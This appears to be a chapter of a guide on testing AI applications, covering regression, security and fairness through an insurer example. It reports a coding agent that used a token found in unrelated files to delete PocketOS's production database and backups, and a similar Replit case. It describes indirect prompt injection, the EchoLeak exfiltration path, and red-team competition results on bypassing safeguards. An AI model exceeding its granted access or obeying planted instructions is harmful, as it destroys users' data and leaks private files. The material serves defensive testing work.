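In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The database held the live data that PocketOS's customers relied on. The company's founder, Crane (2026), reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the database and its volume-level backups in a single call to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider.

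According to Crane's account, as reported by the website Botcrawl, the agent ran into a credential problem in the staging system, a separate copy used for trying out changes. It searched files unrelated to its task, found an access token for Railway, and used it to delete the wrong storage volume. Crane described 30 hours of chaos. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that, according to Crane and the infrastructure provider, PocketOS later got its data back.

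When someone asked for an explanation, the agent wrote a list of the safety rules it had broken. This list, which Crane called a confession, is weak evidence of what went wrong because a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any mistake. Crane blamed failures at both vendors, and most public information about the incident comes from him.

A standard coding test would probably have missed the problem. Such tests check whether the finished code works, usually in an isolated environment with no production database to delete.

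Tests that introduce deliberate faults come closer to testing for this incident. Rabanser and colleagues made logins and tools fail at random, and most agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without the faults. But their robustness score counts only completed tasks, so an agent that got past a failed login by using a token from an unrelated file would have scored well. A test for this incident would need a broken credential, a decoy token in a file outside the task, and a rule that fails any run in which the agent uses the token. Even with that setup, the team might need many runs to see the agent use it.

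The most dependable test would have been for an engineer, without any AI model, to use the token to delete a dummy volume and then try to restore it from the backups. If Crane's account is right, the first attempt would have shown that one call could delete both the volume and its backups. The insurer can similarly check whether the credential behind its refund tool also works on other parts of the payment system.

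A similar incident occurred in 2025, when an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues argue that testing with reworded instructions and scoring the severity of errors could have given early warning. They matched these tests to the incident afterwards and did not run them on Replit's agent, so their argument benefits from hindsight. By April 2026, however, anyone testing a coding agent had good reason to include a deleted database among the possible failures.

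### Breakage after a change

Many companies cannot tell whether a new model has improved their product. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that 17 had little confidence that model updates improved their products. Seven had no explicit criteria for judging quality, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. The sample is small, but the problem is easy to understand, because a company without a stable set of tests has no baseline to compare the new version against.

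Changing the software that runs a model can worsen results even if the model stays the same. Lu and colleagues gave agents 94 tasks from seven companies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 when it ran in the coding product Claude Code and 53.45 when it ran in Codex, another coding product.

Many models let the customer choose how much reasoning to pay for before each answer, and this setting can also change which model performs better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4% of families at the highest setting, compared with 83.4% for the older GPT-6 Astra. At the low setting, the older model's score fell by 2.5 points and the newer one's by at least 18. A company that used the low setting to save money would have gone from about 81% to 74% or less by upgrading, even though the published scores at the highest setting suggested an improvement. The margins of error are several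 points wide, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

A team learns more from a regression test if it compares the old and new versions case by case. Suppose the insurer's old version gets 3 of 150 accounts wrong and the new one gets 13 wrong. The error rates are 2% and 8.7%, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Comparing individual accounts gives stronger evidence that the new version is worse, because it fixed two of the old mistakes but made 12 new ones. If the versions were equally good, each of these 14 changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a new mistake, and a split this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time.

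Running the old version twice also helps. Some accounts will change from right to wrong between the two runs by chance, and the team needs to know how many before it blames the new model. The team should also read the 12 new mistakes one by one. If all of them are on accounts with late payments, the cause may be one misunderstood field that a programmer can correct in an afternoon.

### Failures that nobody imagined

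A test set covers only failures that someone thought of or had already seen. A larger set helps with rare versions of a familiar problem, but not with kinds of failure that none of its questions address. Companies can look for these by exploring the application freely, generating new cases, and searching records of real use.

In exploratory testing, people use the application without a fixed list of tests and follow up anything odd. *Humanity's First Exam* began in a similar way. Kelly and colleagues collected elementary mistakes that people had posted on social media after new models came out, and used them to choose which skills to test. Thousands of curious users had found failures that the existing benchmarks were not designed to show. A company with three testers will find far fewer, and it may struggle to reproduce some of them. Exploration is therefore useful for finding ideas for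 tests, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how often something goes wrong.

Generated test cases cost little to produce, and the evidence for making variants of existing questions is fairly strong. *Humanity's First Exam* groups each original question with three variants in a family. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had only one question that caused failures. The original caused the most failures in only about a quarter of failing families, as expected by chance, so a tester who kept only the originals would have missed most of the weak spots. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers discarded variants that no model had failed.

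Generating entirely new scenarios is harder, because test questions written by a language model tend to be ones a language model would predict. AIDX tested Synapxe's health chatbot with about 500 benchmark cases and 700 hostile prompts, and concluded that generated prompts were not enough without realistic user behaviour.

Records of real use include customer questions that nobody at the company would have thought of. Resaro recommends choosing live questions that differ as much as possible from the existing test set, writing correct answers for them, and comparing the application's answers with them. This is better than waiting for complaints, because customers seldom know the right answer. The Air Canada passenger, for example, discovered the chatbot's mistake only when the airline refused him a refund.

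None of these studies used all three methods on the same application and counted the distinct failures each one found, so there is no firm basis for ranking them. Before launch, the insurer has no records to search and has to rely on exploration and generated cases. After launch, reviewing unusual live conversations will probably reveal more per hour than inventing test conversations. Reviewing them afterwards works for refunds because the insurer can correct a mistaken payment when it finds one. It would not have helped PocketOS, because the deletion was the first record of the failure.

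## Testing for security

Attackers can keep trying and learn from each refusal, so a security test has to estimate how well an application resists repeated attempts and how much an attacker could take if one succeeds.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. Many databases take commands in a language called SQL, and attackers learned to type SQL commands into web forms, which badly written programs would pass to the database as their own. Programmers can reliably prevent this *SQL injection* by sending the command and the form's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text.

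A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the system prompt, the customer's message and any retrieved documents as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because training them to favour instructions over data, or marking which text is data, only lowers the chance of confusion. The argument is about current models, and a future design might separate instructions from data.

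Prompt injection is *direct* when the attacker types the instruction into the chat, and *indirect* when the instruction arrives in material that the application reads, such as an email, a web page or an uploaded file. Indirect injection allows attacks by people who have no access to the application. A repair shop, for instance, could plant an instruction in an invoice that an honest customer uploads to an insurer's application. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to LLM applications.

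### Flaws around the model

A hijacked model can only use the powers that the rest of the application gives it. Conventional flaws often decide how much damage an injection does, and some of them let an attacker in without any injection:

- **Excess permissions.** The account behind the refund tool can also change customers' bank details.
- **Shared credentials.** The assistant opens every customer's file with the same password, so the database cannot tell which customer it is serving.
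- **Exposed interfaces.** Someone on the internet can call the refund tool directly, without going through the assistant.
- **Unsafe handling of outputs.** The insurer's website runs code or contacts addresses that appear in the assistant's replies.

An annual Ponemon Institute study, which IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed, covered 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach of an AI model or application, compared with 13% in the previous edition (IBM, 2025). The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (27%).

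IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Many of the others lacked them too, since only 40% of organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data. If both figures describe the same controls, about 52% of the organisations without an AI breach had none. The gap between 92% and 52% suggests that the controls help, but it may partly reflect hindsight, because a company that has just had a breach is more likely to call its controls inadequate. IBM sells security products, and every organisation in the study had a breach of some kind.

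According to IBM, incidents involving prompt injection cost $5.89 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The first figure is probably based on a few dozen incidents at most, because only about 120 to 130 organisations had an AI breach of any kind.

### A security test, step by step

The tester first lists what an attacker would want and what the attacker can reach. For the insurer's assistant, one goal is a payment the insurer does not owe. The attacker might be a customer, who can type messages and upload files, or a repair shop, which can only write invoices.

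Next, the tester plants harmless imitation attacks in the insurer's test copy of the application. Each is a written instruction to do something easy to recognise, such as pay €1 to a test account. Code then searches the record of tool calls for that payment. The test also needs plenty of ordinary invoices to check whether the application wrongly refuses legitimate work.

The last step is to find out what the assistant's permissions would allow if an attack worked. An engineer can check this without a model, as with the token in the PocketOS case, by using the assistant's credential to make the forbidden requests herself. She tries to open another customer's file, refund €101, refund the same payment twice, and send money to an account that is not on file.

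Suppose the insurer tests three goals, with ten scenarios for each and 20 attempts at each scenario.

| Attacker's goal | Successful attempts | What the engineer could do with the assistant's credential |
|---|---|---|
| Get a payment that is not owed | 9 of 200 | Make any number of payments of up to €100 |
| Read another customer's file | 0 of 200 | Open every customer's file |
| Redirect a claim payment to a new bank account | 0 of 200 | Nothing, because the payment system refused |

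The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, is 1.5% overall and 4.5% for payments. But the most urgent repair is to the protection of customer files, even though no attack reached them, because a more skilled attacker might and the shared credential would then open all of them. The insurer can replace it with one that opens only the file of the customer who has logged in. The engineer then repeats her request, and the database blocks it. She needs to run this test only once for each kind of request and again after any change, because a database rule produces the same result every time.

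### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 2% per attempt, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 100.

In practice, repeated attack attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%. VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, and Anthropic published results for two newer models in July 2026.

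| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the chance of success because successful attacks cluster in certain scenarios, as the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* clustered in certain questions. A company should therefore measure the chance of success at several numbers of attempts and check which scenarios the attacks succeeded in. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5 operating a computer, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, about 15 in all. All of them were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%. The average would understate the risk for a company whose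 application resembled that scenario.

The number of attempts an attacker can make also depends on whether anyone is monitoring the system. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and leave traces as they do. If the insurer locked an account after five suspicious messages, an attacker with a 2% chance per attempt would have about a 10% chance of succeeding before the lock. The insurer can test its monitoring by recording how many attempts its red team makes before staff notice. But locking accounts does little against the repair shop, because many honest customers submit its invoices.

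### Two public competitions

The largest bodies of evidence come from two competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Participants competed for prize money by trying to get agents with simulated tools to break their rules.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first competition, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks, and the gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action (36.8% against 4.2%). Participants chose where to spend their effort, so some of the gap may come from the scenarios. The gap is still a strong reason for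 companies to test more than what users type.

In the second competition, attackers also had to keep the agent's reply from revealing the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 indirect attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the best model failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results. Successes continued at a steady pace throughout the competition, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

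These percentages depend on what the organisers counted. The 8,648 successes are 3% of all attempts but 13% of those that participants chose to submit for judging. An attack counted only if the agent's reply concealed it, so the published rates leave out harmful actions that the reply revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the reply concealed it in only about half of those. Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. The insurer should count every harmful action, because it loses its €100 whether or not the assistant mentions the payment.

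The second competition's lower rates do not show that models had become safer, because the two events used different scenarios, definitions of success and denominators.

Differences between models within one competition are more informative. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that such comparisons can help companies choose a model. General ability is a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

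Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But "upper limit" is too strong, because a more skilled group of participants might have done better. A few skilled people had a large influence on the results, and four individuals each supplied one of the five families of attack that worked most widely. Similarly, if a company's own red team fails to break an application, the application could be secure or the team could lack skill.

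### Why fixed lists of attacks mislead

The easiest security test is to run a list of known attacks and count how many work. The result depends greatly on where the attacks came from. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model. No attack that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. A strong model can therefore resist every attack on a list collected from weak models and still be vulnerable to others.

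To limit misuse, the organisers published only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but failed to transfer to any closed-source model. An insurer that relied on this free set to test a commercial GPT or Claude model could see all 95 attacks fail and learn almost nothing about the model's security. The published test software is more useful because a company can load it with its own attacks.

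Developers can also train their models against a fixed list. Earlier research cited by Dziemian and colleagues found that attackers who adapted to a defence could easily get past it, even when its reported attack success rate was 0%. CAISI wants security tests to evolve constantly, as attackers do. David C similarly argues that filters that block known phrases can't cover the endless ways to reword an attack.

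Old attacks are still useful as a regression test, but the insurer has to run each one several times. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed. If an attack works half the time and fails in a single run after a repair, the repair may have done nothing. Five failures in a row are better evidence, because an unrepaired application would produce them only about 3% of the time.

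### Developers' own figures

Developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These reports became much more detailed in 2025 and 2026, though developers measure different things.

Anthropic stopped using the attacks from the 2025 competition because its models were scoring at or near the maximum, according to its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. It moved to 1,130 newer attacks from 28 scenarios, chosen because they worked on many models. The chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had helped to create the benchmark. Its models ran without extra safeguards, while the rival services may have had some, which if anything would have favoured the rivals.

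The same card reports tests meant to imitate attackers who refine their methods. The table shows results for three models with extended reasoning on. The safeguards check what the model reads for planted instructions and, in the browser test, also block dangerous tool calls.

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
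|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| | | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| | | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| | | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| | | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
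| | | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| | | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 was far more robust on every task than Opus 4.8, released two months earlier. Mythos 5 was about as robust as Opus 5 at writing code but eight times as easy to hijack in a browser, so a good result on one kind of work is weak evidence about another. The success rate per attempt can also overstate how much safeguards help. When Opus 4.8 was writing code, safeguards cut that rate from 7.03% to 2.09%, but a persistent attacker still succeeded in 15 of the 40 scenarios.

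The coding test was less demanding than it looks because the attacking program had refined its methods on earlier models before Anthropic applied it to the new ones, so it was not fully adapted to Opus 5. No attack succeeded in the browser test's 129 scenarios, but by the rule of three, the true success rate could still be up to about 2%, even before considering that attackers do not choose at random. That result also applies to Anthropic's own browser product, and a company that builds its own application on the model cannot assume that it gets the same safeguards.

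A single developer's figures are also hard to compare over time. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic reported that 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded without safeguards and 1.4% with them. In the newer test, 31.5% of attacks succeeded against the later and generally stronger Opus 4.8, probably because the attacks were harder. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

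OpenAI has disclosed less. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* notes that the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks delivered by one route. OpenAI later acknowledged that its newest models had saturated the usual robustness tests. It trained a model called GPT-Red to find new attacks, found that its earlier models were highly vulnerable to them, and used them to train GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks still succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through direct chat.

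GPT-6 Sol also resisted direct attacks better than indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. This means that 1 in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with about 1 in 35 indirect attacks. An insurer that saw only the figure for direct attacks would badly underestimate the risk of letting its assistant read invoices.

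### EchoLeak

In 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper named after the flaw, describes how an attacker with no account at the company and no way to query Copilot could exploit it just by emailing an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about something sensitive, Copilot could process the attacker's email along with company material, and information from its answer could then reach the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

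The flaw exposed everything Copilot could read for that employee: her emails and every file she had access to. The attack got past several defences Microsoft already had in place, including a classifier to detect injection, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and browser settings that restricted which sites the page could contact. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything.

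Testing the classifier alone could have produced a good score and missed the flaw, because the leak required weaknesses in several parts. To test the whole path, an engineer can put a made-up secret in one file and a simulated attack in an email from outside, ask an ordinary question, and record every outside address that the employee's screen contacts. The system fails the test if the secret leaves the company, whatever the written answer says.

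Copilot could read only what the employee could, so it did not have excess permissions in the usual sense and would have passed a check that looked only for access beyond the employee's own. The danger came from combining private files, text from a stranger and a way to send data out of the company.

### Lower the attack rate or limit the damage

Developers put much of their effort into making attacks fail. In Anthropic's browser test, the share of attack attempts that succeeded without safeguards fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.70% for Opus 5. A company could reasonably set a maximum attack success rate for release, choose a robust model, add filters, and test until the system meets the limit.

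In the NCSC's advice, David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and that companies should design for attacks that succeed, using ordinary code to restrict what the model can do. David C also recommends that a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. Dziemian and colleagues also call for defences in the design of the system, after finding that one family of attacks worked in 21 scenarios with only small changes. OpenAI has admitted that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls prevention "impossible in the general case" but welcomes rapid progress in specific cases.

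Limiting permissions makes an assistant less useful. Under the NCSC's rule, Copilot could not have read an outsider's email while it had access to the employee's files, so EchoLeak would have failed. But Copilot also could not have checked a supplier's email against the company's contract, which is the sort of task people buy such a product to do.

Permissions also cannot stop an attacker from misusing an action that the application needs. In one of the competition's scenarios, the attacker tried to make an email assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read, and an email assistant has to be able to mark messages as read. The insurer can use ordinary code to check each premium refund against the payment records, so that a planted instruction cannot trigger a refund the insurer does not owe. It cannot check goodwill payments this way, because no record gives the correct amount.

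The expected loss from attacks is the number of attempts times the success rate times the damage from each success. Suppose attackers try 1,000 times a month to obtain a €100 goodwill payment, and 2% of attempts succeed. The insurer then loses €2,000 a month. Either cutting the success rate to 0.2% or capping payments at €10 would reduce that loss to €200, so the insurer can choose whichever is cheaper or annoys fewer customers.

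Customer files are different because a single successful attack could expose them all if the assistant holds a credential for every file. At a success rate of 0.2%, about two in 1,000 attempts would succeed. If the credential is limited to the logged-in customer, each success exposes at most one file. Permission tests should therefore come first, especially since they need few resources and give definite results. The insurer can then focus its red team on the actions that permissions have to leave open, such as goodwill payments, and set a maximum success rate for attacks on those. If even a rare success would be intolerable and permissions can't contain it, David C advises that the job may not be a good use for a language model.

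## Testing for fairness

To find unfairness, such as smaller goodwill payments to customers with Turkish names, a tester usually has to compare conversations. She has to decide what to compare, between which groups, and how large a difference has to be to matter.

### Decisions, service and content

An application can be unfair in its decisions about people, in how well it works for them, and in how its output describes them.

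| What may be unfair | Example at the insurer | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The assistant offers goodwill payments less often to customers with Turkish names | Each group's rate of favourable outcomes, or of wrong decisions |
| Quality of service | It misunderstands more complaints in Portuguese | Each group's share of requests handled correctly |
| Content | It tells a woman to ask her husband about the car insurance | Share of replies that contain a stereotype |

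*Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) explains how to choose between the two measures for decisions. Bouchard works at CVS Health, a US pharmacy and health insurance company. If groups should receive an outcome about equally often, as in screening job applicants, the company compares rates. If the right answer may differ between groups, as in predicting disease, it compares errors. When a decision helps someone, such as a refund, the error to watch is refusing someone entitled to it. When a decision penalises someone, such as sending a claim to fraud investigators, the error to watch is accusing an honest person.

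The insurer can compare quality of service by translating the complaints in its refund test into Portuguese and counting the wrong decisions in each language. A native speaker should check the translations first, because a clumsy translation could cause errors that complaints written by Portuguese speakers would not.

Stereotypes are harder to count. Bouchard uses a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories, to estimate the share of replies that contain a stereotype. Classifiers have their own biases. For example, those that detect toxic language are more likely to wrongly flag text that mentions minority groups, so people need to check a sample of the results.

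### The selection-rate ratio

Suppose the assistant offers a goodwill payment to 60% of complaining customers with German names and 45% of those with Turkish names. The *selection-rate ratio* is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the most favoured group:

45% / 60% = 0.75

US agencies that enforce employment law apply a *four-fifths rule* to this ratio. They generally regard a figure below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls it "merely a rule of thumb". The rule also does not formally apply to a European insurer's payments.

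A ratio of 0.75 warrants investigation but does not explain the gap. Customers with Turkish names might complain more often about short delays, for which the assistant rarely pays anyone. The gap could also be due to chance. If only 20 customers in each group had complained, the rates would amount to 12 payments in one group and 9 in the other, and two groups treated identically would often differ by that much.

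A ratio above 0.8 does not show that the assistant is fair. With 2,000 customers in each group, rates of 60% and 54% give a ratio of 0.90, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about once in 8,000 tests. The ratio also depends on which outcome is measured. If the assistant grants 98% of one group's refund requests and 92% of another's, the ratio of approvals is 0.94, but the assistant refuses the second group four times as often.

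### Counterfactual tests

To find out whether the name itself makes a difference, a tester can run a *counterfactual test*, which means running the same input twice with only a personal attribute changed. Economists have long tested human employers in this way, by sending them matching résumés under different names. For the insurer, the test could go as follows:

1. **Choose the cases.** The team takes 780 past complaints for which a goodwill payment was possible but not certain, and removes the personal details. Complaints that always or never earn a payment would reveal little.
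2. **Make the pairs.** One copy of each complaint gets a Turkish name and the other a German name, in the customer file and email address as well as the signature. The team uses many names from each group, because any single name could have an effect of its own.
3. **Run both copies.** Each copy goes through the whole application in a fresh conversation, with the test database reset.
4. **Record the outcome.** Code checks whether the assistant offered a payment, and how much.
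5. **Count the changes.** The outcome is the same in 749 pairs. In 23 pairs only the customer with the German name gets a payment, and in 8 only the customer with the Turkish name does.
6. **Measure the noise.** The team also runs some complaints twice under the same name, to see how often the outcome changes by chance.

The difference is 15 payments in 780 pairs, or 1.9 percentage points. If names made no difference, the 31 changes would split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 23 to 8 would happen only about 1% of the time. The assistant therefore seems to respond to names, but they account for only about 2 of the 15 points between the two groups in live use. The rest must come from something else in the conversations, which may include legitimate factors, such as the length of the delay, and illegitimate ones, such as imperfect grammar.

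Names are an imprecise way to signal ethnicity. If the team replaces Mehmet Yılmaz with Maximilian von Stetten, the customer's apparent social class changes too. The team can separate the two by adding pairs of German names that suggest different classes. If swapping those names changes the outcome just as often, class may explain much of the effect.

Real complaints also contain other clues to the customer's background, such as a mention of a mosque, a neighbourhood or a relative abroad, or a writing style that may suggest a first language. If the team changes only the name, a complaint from "Maximilian" may still say that he missed a call during Friday prayers, and the model may infer that he is Muslim. If the team removes every clue, the complaints no longer resemble real ones. The team can instead write some pairs in which all the clues change together, but it then cannot tell which clue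 affected the model's response.

### Why pairs need fewer cases

Suppose the insurer wants to detect a gap of 2 points, such as 51% against 49%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% *power*, meaning that the test would detect a real gap of this size four times in five. If it compares separate complaints from two groups, the number it needs is:

cases per group ≈ 7.85 × (0.51 × 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.51) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

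The 7.85 comes from the chosen false-alarm risk and statistical power. The test needs nearly 20,000 runs because the complaints differ. One customer waited two days for a reply and another waited two months, and these differences make a small effect of the customer's name hard to detect.

In a counterfactual test, both copies describe the same wait, so only the pairs whose outcome changes carry information about the name. If 4% of pairs change, a 2-point gap means that 3% change in one direction and 1% in the other:

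pairs ≈ 7.85 × (0.04 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 780

That is 1,560 runs, about a twelfth as many. The saving depends on how steady the application's decisions are.

| Pairs whose outcome changes | Pairs needed to detect a 2-point gap |
|---|---|
| 4% | 780 |
| 20% | 3,900 |
| 50% | 9,800 |

In the last row, the two copies agree no more often than they would by chance, so pairing does not reduce the number of cases needed. The insurer can use the noise runs in step 6 to see in advance which row is likely to apply. The calculation also assumes 780 different complaints rather than a few repeated under many names.

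A 2-point gap between selection rates near 50% gives a ratio of 0.96, so a company that relied on the four-fifths rule would miss it.

### Bias that appears with realistic context

Many experiments on bias in language models use hiring because the decision is important and résumés are easy to vary. Early studies suggested that telling the model in the prompt not to discriminate removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this instruction still worked when the prompt looked more like a real employer's.

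One study used real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. The model decided whether to offer each candidate an interview. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With simple prompts, the bias was close to zero, as in the earlier studies.

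Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. When they added Meta's details, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for the open model Mistral Small 24B. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was between 6 and 9 points. The largest gap in the main results was 12 points.

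When the commercial models had to write out brief reasoning before deciding, the racial gap disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A company could therefore test its prompt, find no bias, and then unknowingly introduce bias by adding one sentence about being selective.

In every case, the bias favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing it, but removing that language made little difference. A team that checked only whether Black or female candidates did worse would have recorded a pass. A team that used the four-fifths rule might have done the same, since interview rates of 55% and 46% differ by 9 points but give a ratio of 0.84, above the rule's 0.8 threshold.

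Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning for those decisions never mentioned race or gender. A reviewer reading a single rejection would have found a plausible reason for it, and would have had to compare the paired résumés' results to see that the model had not applied that reason to the other candidate.

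Another experiment removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also suggest prestige or a region. However, the gap shrank when they neutralised patterns in the models' internal activity that they had linked to race using separate texts. Race was therefore probably part of the explanation, and deleting names from an application is a weak safeguard.

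That internal correction kept bias below 2.5 points in all the tests. It lowered scores on a general knowledge exam by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. A company that runs an open model could use the correction, but the insurer cannot, because it only exchanges text with its supplier.

Adding realistic detail to a prompt does not always increase bias. Karvonen and Marks cite a large 2025 study by An and colleagues that included job descriptions and locations and found biases of only 1 to 2 points. Their own prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, which might give a model more relevant information to judge. They also tested only two racial groups and two genders. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used, so the sizes of the gaps may have changed. For a company, the more useful finding is that bias depends on context, so the company has to test with its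 own full prompt.

### General benchmarks and tests for one use

A general bias benchmark gives every model the same prompts so that buyers can compare the models. Bouchard argues that buyers can learn little from the results about a particular use. He tested five models from OpenAI and Google on five sets of prompts, collecting about 25,000 responses from each model on each set. The table shows, for two of the models, the share of responses that a classifier marked as containing a stereotype.

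| Prompts | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes, with a question about whether the model agrees | 11.8% | 23.0% |
| Conversations to summarise | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Open-ended sentences about men or women | 7.7% | 2.5% |

A company choosing a model to summarise customers' calls would prefer GPT-4o based on the first row and GPT-4o mini based on the second. Even the second row needs careful interpretation, because the test may count a faithful summary as a failure if someone in the conversation voiced a stereotype.

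The rate of toxic language varied even more. GPT-4o produced it in 18.1% of responses to prompts chosen to provoke it, 0.3% of responses to harmless ones, and almost none of its summaries. On the provocative prompts, the models' rates ranged from 18.1% to 64.5%, a wider spread than four of the five models showed across all the sets of prompts. Bouchard's conclusion that results always vary more between sets of prompts than between models is therefore too strong. A general benchmark can help a company rule out a poor model, but it cannot replace a test on the company's own prompts.

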